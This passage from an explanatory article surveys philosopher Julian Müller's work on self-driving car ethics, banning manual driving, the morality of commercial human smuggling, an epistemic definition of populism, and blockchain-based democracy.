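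Hölzer's article responds to *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose recommendations are closer to Gogoll and Müller's. Paulo and Kirchmair want regulators to reduce risk, ignore personal characteristics and save the greater number, but also to have cars interfere as little as possible. They rely partly on a survey in which, they report, 81.6% of participants preferred to save more lives even when treating both groups equally was an option. Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary data and thinks they reversed the figures, with 81.6% preferring equal treatment and only 17.9% preferring to save more lives. If Hölzer is right, saving the greater number has less public support than its defenders suppose.

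Braking by default would not remove the prisoner's dilemma, because cars also distribute risk in ordinary traffic, for instance by how much room they leave a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. Krügel makes this point about everyday driving in a study based on a representative survey in Germany. Bracanović quotes an example from Bonnefon and colleagues that shows how competition might affect how cars distribute risk. Two companies sell cars that prevent 80% of traffic deaths. The first company's cars split the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, while the second's split them nine to one in favour of passengers. Buyers would flock to the second company, and more pedestrians would die as a result. No car in this example has to count people or choose a victim, so Gogoll and Müller's case for a common rule is stronger here than in the tunnel.

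Krügel's survey also gives some reason to think the problem is less severe than they feared, because participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. But that willingness may not last if people see others buying cars that don't share the risk.

### Banning manual driving

Müller and Gogoll's next article, *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020), dealt with the people who would still want to drive themselves. Müller had presented the idea in Hamburg in July 2018. They argue that if self-driving cars become significantly safer than human drivers, manually driven cars should disappear from regular traffic.

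Müller and Gogoll's argument depends on why people accept the danger of traffic today. They argue that the risk each driver imposes on others is not negligible, and that people do not accept such risks without some form of compensation. They support this with a thought experiment about a hand grenade, adapted from the philosopher Jason Brennan's libertarian case for compulsory vaccination. Today, the compensation is plausibly mobility, since each driver puts up with the danger from others in return for being able to drive too. If self-driving cars offered the same mobility at a fraction of the risk, someone who drove by hand for pleasure would be exposing others to extra danger without compensating them.

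The law already treats some driving this way. Countries differ in how much safety they trade for convenience, but they usually forbid risks they consider unnecessary, such as drunk driving. Even on the German Autobahn, which has no general speed limit, drivers must adapt their speed to the conditions and can be liable if they cause an accident by driving too fast.

This case is less speculative than the one about crash settings, because it requires no agreement on whom a car should save. But it does require self-driving cars to be much safer everywhere people drive, and affordable enough that a ban would not take away anyone's mobility. Enthusiasts could also offer to compensate others financially, for example through very high insurance premiums, and a contractarian would have to explain why that is not enough.

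Müller and Gogoll expect resistance from people who love driving, and end by proposing a way to reconcile the ban with that hobby. The ban would apply only to regular traffic, so people could still drive by hand on a closed track.

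## What has Müller said about migration, populism and artificial intelligence?

Müller has written much more about populism than about migration or artificial intelligence. He defines populism as an ideology whose followers think that political truth is obvious, and he concludes that it is incompatible with liberal democracy. His best-known work on migration is a moral analysis of people who smuggle migrants for money. His only published work on artificial intelligence is about self-driving cars, though he has also given talks and taught courses on the subject.

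### Human smuggling

During the European refugee crisis, many people were outraged at the smugglers who took refugees across borders for money. In *The ethics of commercial human smuggling*, Müller (2018) asked whether this outrage was justified, and noted that moral philosophers had paid the subject almost no attention. He had given two early talks on it, in Munich in 2016 and at Georgetown University in 2017, under the title "In Defense of Commercial Human Smuggling", which makes his own sympathies fairly clear.

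Müller begins by asking whether smuggling is inherently wrong. Cullen and Cavin (2026) apply his distinction between inherently and contingently wrong acts to refugee boats in Asia. They explain that inherently wrong acts, such as murder or rape, are wrong in any situation, while contingently wrong acts are wrong only in some circumstances. They consider smuggling contingently wrong. If they are right, critics can't condemn someone just for being a smuggler and have to show what that person did wrong.

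Kevin Rudd, as Australian prime minister, called people smugglers "the absolute scum of the earth". Hidalgo (2016), who quotes Rudd, identifies two complaints behind such remarks, that smugglers exploit desperate people and that they help only for profit. Smugglers also break the law. Müller cites works on exploitation and on resistance to unjust immigration laws, which bear on the charges of exploitation and lawbreaking.

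The complaint about profit is the weakest, since a dentist who works only for money still helps the patient. Exploitation is harder to judge. Cullen and Cavin think a fee is acceptable if the refugees agree to it and benefit, and if it compensates the smuggler for costs and risks. They also require the smuggler to be honest about the dangers, provide the safest boat available, and not use violence or withhold food. But a family with no other way out might agree to pay ten times the cost of the crossing and still be better off. Consent and benefit therefore can't show that a price is fair, and often only the smuggler knows the costs.

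Cullen and Cavin argue that saving a life matters more than an immigration offence, especially when rich states block the legal routes to asylum. This is convincing for refugees fleeing persecution. It is less convincing for people leaving a poor but safe country, who also use commercial smugglers.

Refugees seem to judge smugglers by their conduct. Cullen and Cavin cite a 2023 survey in which about 70% of Rohingya refugees regarded smugglers as criminals because of the violence at sea, but also as essential. They contrast this with Tuan Anh Le, who left Vietnam by boat in 1981. He helped to build the boat, collect the fares and keep order on board, and he shot at pirates. The United States resettled him, though many countries would now treat him as a smuggler.

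Other philosophers have since taken up the question. Aloyo and Cusumano (2018) asked what conditions make smuggling permissible and how far the people who smuggle migrants to Europe meet them. Zuccarelli (2024), in *Permissible People Smuggling and the Duty of Rescue*, went further, arguing that in extreme circumstances smuggling becomes a humanitarian duty, which falls on organisations and only indirectly on individuals.

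### What populists believe

Political scientists disagree about what kind of thing populism is. Some call it a style of speech that sets "the people" against "the elite", and others a strategy for winning and keeping power. Cas Mudde calls it a "thin" ideology, whose followers see society as divided into a pure people and a corrupt elite and want politics to express the people's general will. Critics reply that populists share no founding texts, heroes or grand narrative, so their beliefs are not coherent enough to be an ideology.

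Müller (2023), in *An Epistemic Account of Populism*, sides with Mudde on the ideology but thinks its core is a view about knowledge. He compares an ideology to the grammar of a language, which native speakers follow without being able to state the rules. Because people use the word "populism" in conflicting ways, he doesn't try to capture everything they mean by it. He proposes a more precise concept and asks readers to judge it by how much it explains, a method that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. The article, which appeared in print in 2025, ascribes four principles to populists:

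1. Common good objectivism: there is an objective common good, and a truth about which policies serve it.
2. Epistemic optimism: ordinary people can reliably tell by common sense whether a political statement is true, because its truth is self-evident.
3. Moral optimism: ordinary people have an effective desire to pursue the common good.
4. Corruption theory of disagreement: political disagreement persists because the elite is morally or epistemically corrupt.

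People are morally corrupt in this sense if they pretend to disagree for ulterior motives, and epistemically corrupt if they can't see the truth even when someone shows it to them.

The second principle, the distinctive one, requires ordinary people only to recognise the right policy, not to come up with it, so populists can still rely on experts of their own choosing. Müller had criticised a similar assumption in Landemore and Page's model of deliberation. One of his examples is the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán. When asked why he refused to take part in election debates, Orbán replied that the alternatives were obvious, and compared the economy to a road blocked by a fallen tree, which calls for thirty strong lads and no theories. Donald Trump claimed that on every major issue "the people are right and the governing elite are wrong", then listed taxes, trade and foreign policy. Müller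 points out that people would not know what to do about such technical questions through moral purity alone.

Müller uses the four principles and some further assumptions to derive ten attitudes that researchers commonly attribute to populists. If a country's unemployment has been high for ten years, for example, a populist can reason that the right policy is obvious, so politicians must know it and would have adopted it if they meant well. Since they haven't, the populist concludes that they are corrupt, and so are the newspapers that fail to demand the policy. Believing that nobody can honestly disagree, the populist sees no need for a parliament with many factions, compromise or expert debate, and wants a referendum and a strong leader. If that leader takes office and unemployment stays high, the populist assumes the policy cannot be at fault, concludes that someone is sabotaging it, and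 can justify authoritarian measures against the saboteurs.

Müller thinks Mudde cannot explain this hostility to institutions. People who all care about the working poor may still disagree about whether a minimum wage helps them. Even a morally united people would therefore need a way to settle disagreements about how to achieve their goals, and would have good reason to keep parliaments and compromise.

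This is a real gap in Mudde's account, though he could fill it by adding that populists also think the right means are obvious. Müller needs extra assumptions too, for example that populists believe their own leader is uncorrupted. Without that one, the step to authoritarian rule fails, because parliaments, courts and a free press also exist to catch rulers who abuse their power. A populist who thinks power corrupted the last elite has a reason to keep these institutions in case power corrupts the next one.

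In *Power to the People*, Tushnet and Bugarič (2022) also deny that populists are committed in principle to governing only by plebiscite. They discuss newer ways of giving citizens a larger part in government, while acknowledging that referendums can be badly designed and override minority rights.

In *Populism, Expertise, and Intellectual Autonomy*, Hazlett defines populism as a style of political rhetoric that describes a struggle between the people and corrupt elites. Distrust of experts often accompanies this rhetoric but is not part of the definition. A candidate who campaigns against bribery in a country where ministers do take bribes may therefore count as a populist for Hazlett, even if she thinks economic policy is difficult and her opponents are often sincere. She is not a populist under Müller's definition, and he sees this as an advantage because the term would otherwise cover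 movements with very different beliefs. In a talk at Oxford in July 2025, reported by the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS 2025), Müller contrasted John McCain, who disagreed with Barack Obama respectfully, with Trump, who spread conspiracy theories about Obama.

### Why populism conflicts with liberal democracy

Liberal democrats assume that human judgement is fallible and that free people will keep disagreeing even when they reason well. Müller defines populists as people who think anyone who persistently disagrees with them is corrupt. He adds that fascists reject the moral foundations of liberal democracy, whereas populists reject its epistemic foundations.

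This conclusion follows almost directly from his definition. Müller reserves the word "populist" for people who deny that reasonable disagreement exists, and he leaves open how many of the politicians and voters now called populist fit that description. A party that fully accepted the four principles would have no reason to tolerate an opposition. Whether a particular party accepts them is an empirical question, and its leaders and voters may differ on this.

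In a 2021 chapter, Müller discussed the *cordon sanitaire*, the practice of isolating populist parties politically. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the practice makes the arguments and fears of populists and their sympathisers partly taboo, and extending it to universities conflicts with the aims of science.

He has also discussed populism in two undated interviews with the University of Graz, both given after his appointment there in 2024. In the one on liberalism, he said that populists think everything is simple and that only wicked elites stand in the way. Liberals, by contrast, he said, recognise reasonable disagreement, pursue truth over wishful thinking and believe in the equal dignity of all people. His example of wishful thinking was refusing to modernise the military in the hope of staying out of conflicts. This example is slightly at odds with his point about reasonable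 disagreement, since people can oppose rearmament for other reasons, such as fear of an arms race.

In the other interview, after Trump's re-election in November 2024, Müller told the University of Graz that Trump could damage the foundations of democracy, which depends on honesty and a healthy culture of debate, but that democracies can withstand a lot. He thought centrist parties had paid too little attention to working people. He also predicted that Trump would quickly lose support if incomes fell, because he believed voters ultimately care only about results. Populists as Müller describes them would blame falling incomes on sabotage, so his prediction makes sense only if many of Trump's voters are not populists of this kind.

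### Liberal responses and voting on a blockchain

In January 2025, De Gruyter published *Liberal Responses to Populism*, a collection Müller edited with the economists Karen Horn and Stefan Kolev. It grew out of a workshop held by NOUS, an international network of scholars. The contributors discuss the causes of populism, the compromises that liberals have to make in party politics, and possible remedies, including civic virtues and decentralised migration policies. That April, the three editors also took part in a Berlin workshop on whether liberalism and libertarianism tend towards authoritarianism.

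In his own chapter, written with Dylan Johnson, Müller asks whether a blockchain could cure populism. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, which makes old entries very hard to alter. People can add "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met. According to the University of Graz, these tools might help with a principal-agent problem, in which voters (the principals) choose representatives (their agents) whose interests may differ from theirs and whose conduct is hard to monitor. A permanent public record would make that conduct easier to check, and smart contracts could hold representatives to conditions agreed in advance.

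Johnson and Müller critically assess a more radical version that Allen, Berg and Lane proposed in *Cryptodemocracy* (2019). In a cryptodemocracy, people hold their votes as a kind of property and coordinate how they use them through a cryptographically secured system. According to a reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, voters could delegate or sell their votes on particular issues, and a market would direct votes to the people who care most about the outcome. The reviewer leaves open whether this would lead to rule by the rich, and suggests that voters could adopt rules beforehand to prevent it.

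An invented example shows the danger. A developer wants a quarry that would cost each of a town's 1,000 voters 10 euros, and offers one euro per vote. A single vote almost never decides the result, so each voter gains by selling, whatever the others do. The developer buys 501 votes for 501 euros, and the quarry costs the town 10,000 euros. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the blockchain would worsen it by making the sales easy to enforce.

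Blockchain democracy also has technical and legal limits. *The Limits of Blockchain Democracy* traces major problems to consensus mechanisms, the rules by which the computers agree on what to record. A smart contract also needs conditions that a computer can check. It could release campaign money only if a representative votes for a certain bill, but it couldn't easily test whether she had negotiated a good compromise.

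Even a system that worked perfectly might do little against populism as Müller understands it. If the record showed that a minister had kept every promise and the policy had still failed, a populist would blame someone else for sabotaging it. Better monitoring may help more with voters whose distrust comes from actual broken promises.

### Artificial intelligence

In an author note for the 2025 collection, Horn and colleagues say that Müller has worked on the ethics of AI. His publications on the subject are about self-driving cars. He has also given a talk, "Fairness vs Accuracy in AI decision-Making", twice, at the Responsible AI Forum in Munich in 2021 and at a workshop on practical ethics and digitisation held by the German Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in April 2023. Judging by its title, the talk may be linked to his 2023 article with Ebrahimi Afrouzi on who bears a court's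 mistakes.

Müller taught his Hamburg course on the ethics of AI twice, in the winters of 2022/23 and 2023/24. In the interview on liberalism, he named AI, Covid-19 and migration as problems where people often cannot know in advance what is best to do. He has not published anything on superintelligence or catastrophic risks from AI, and one cannot infer his view on either from this general remark about uncertainty.
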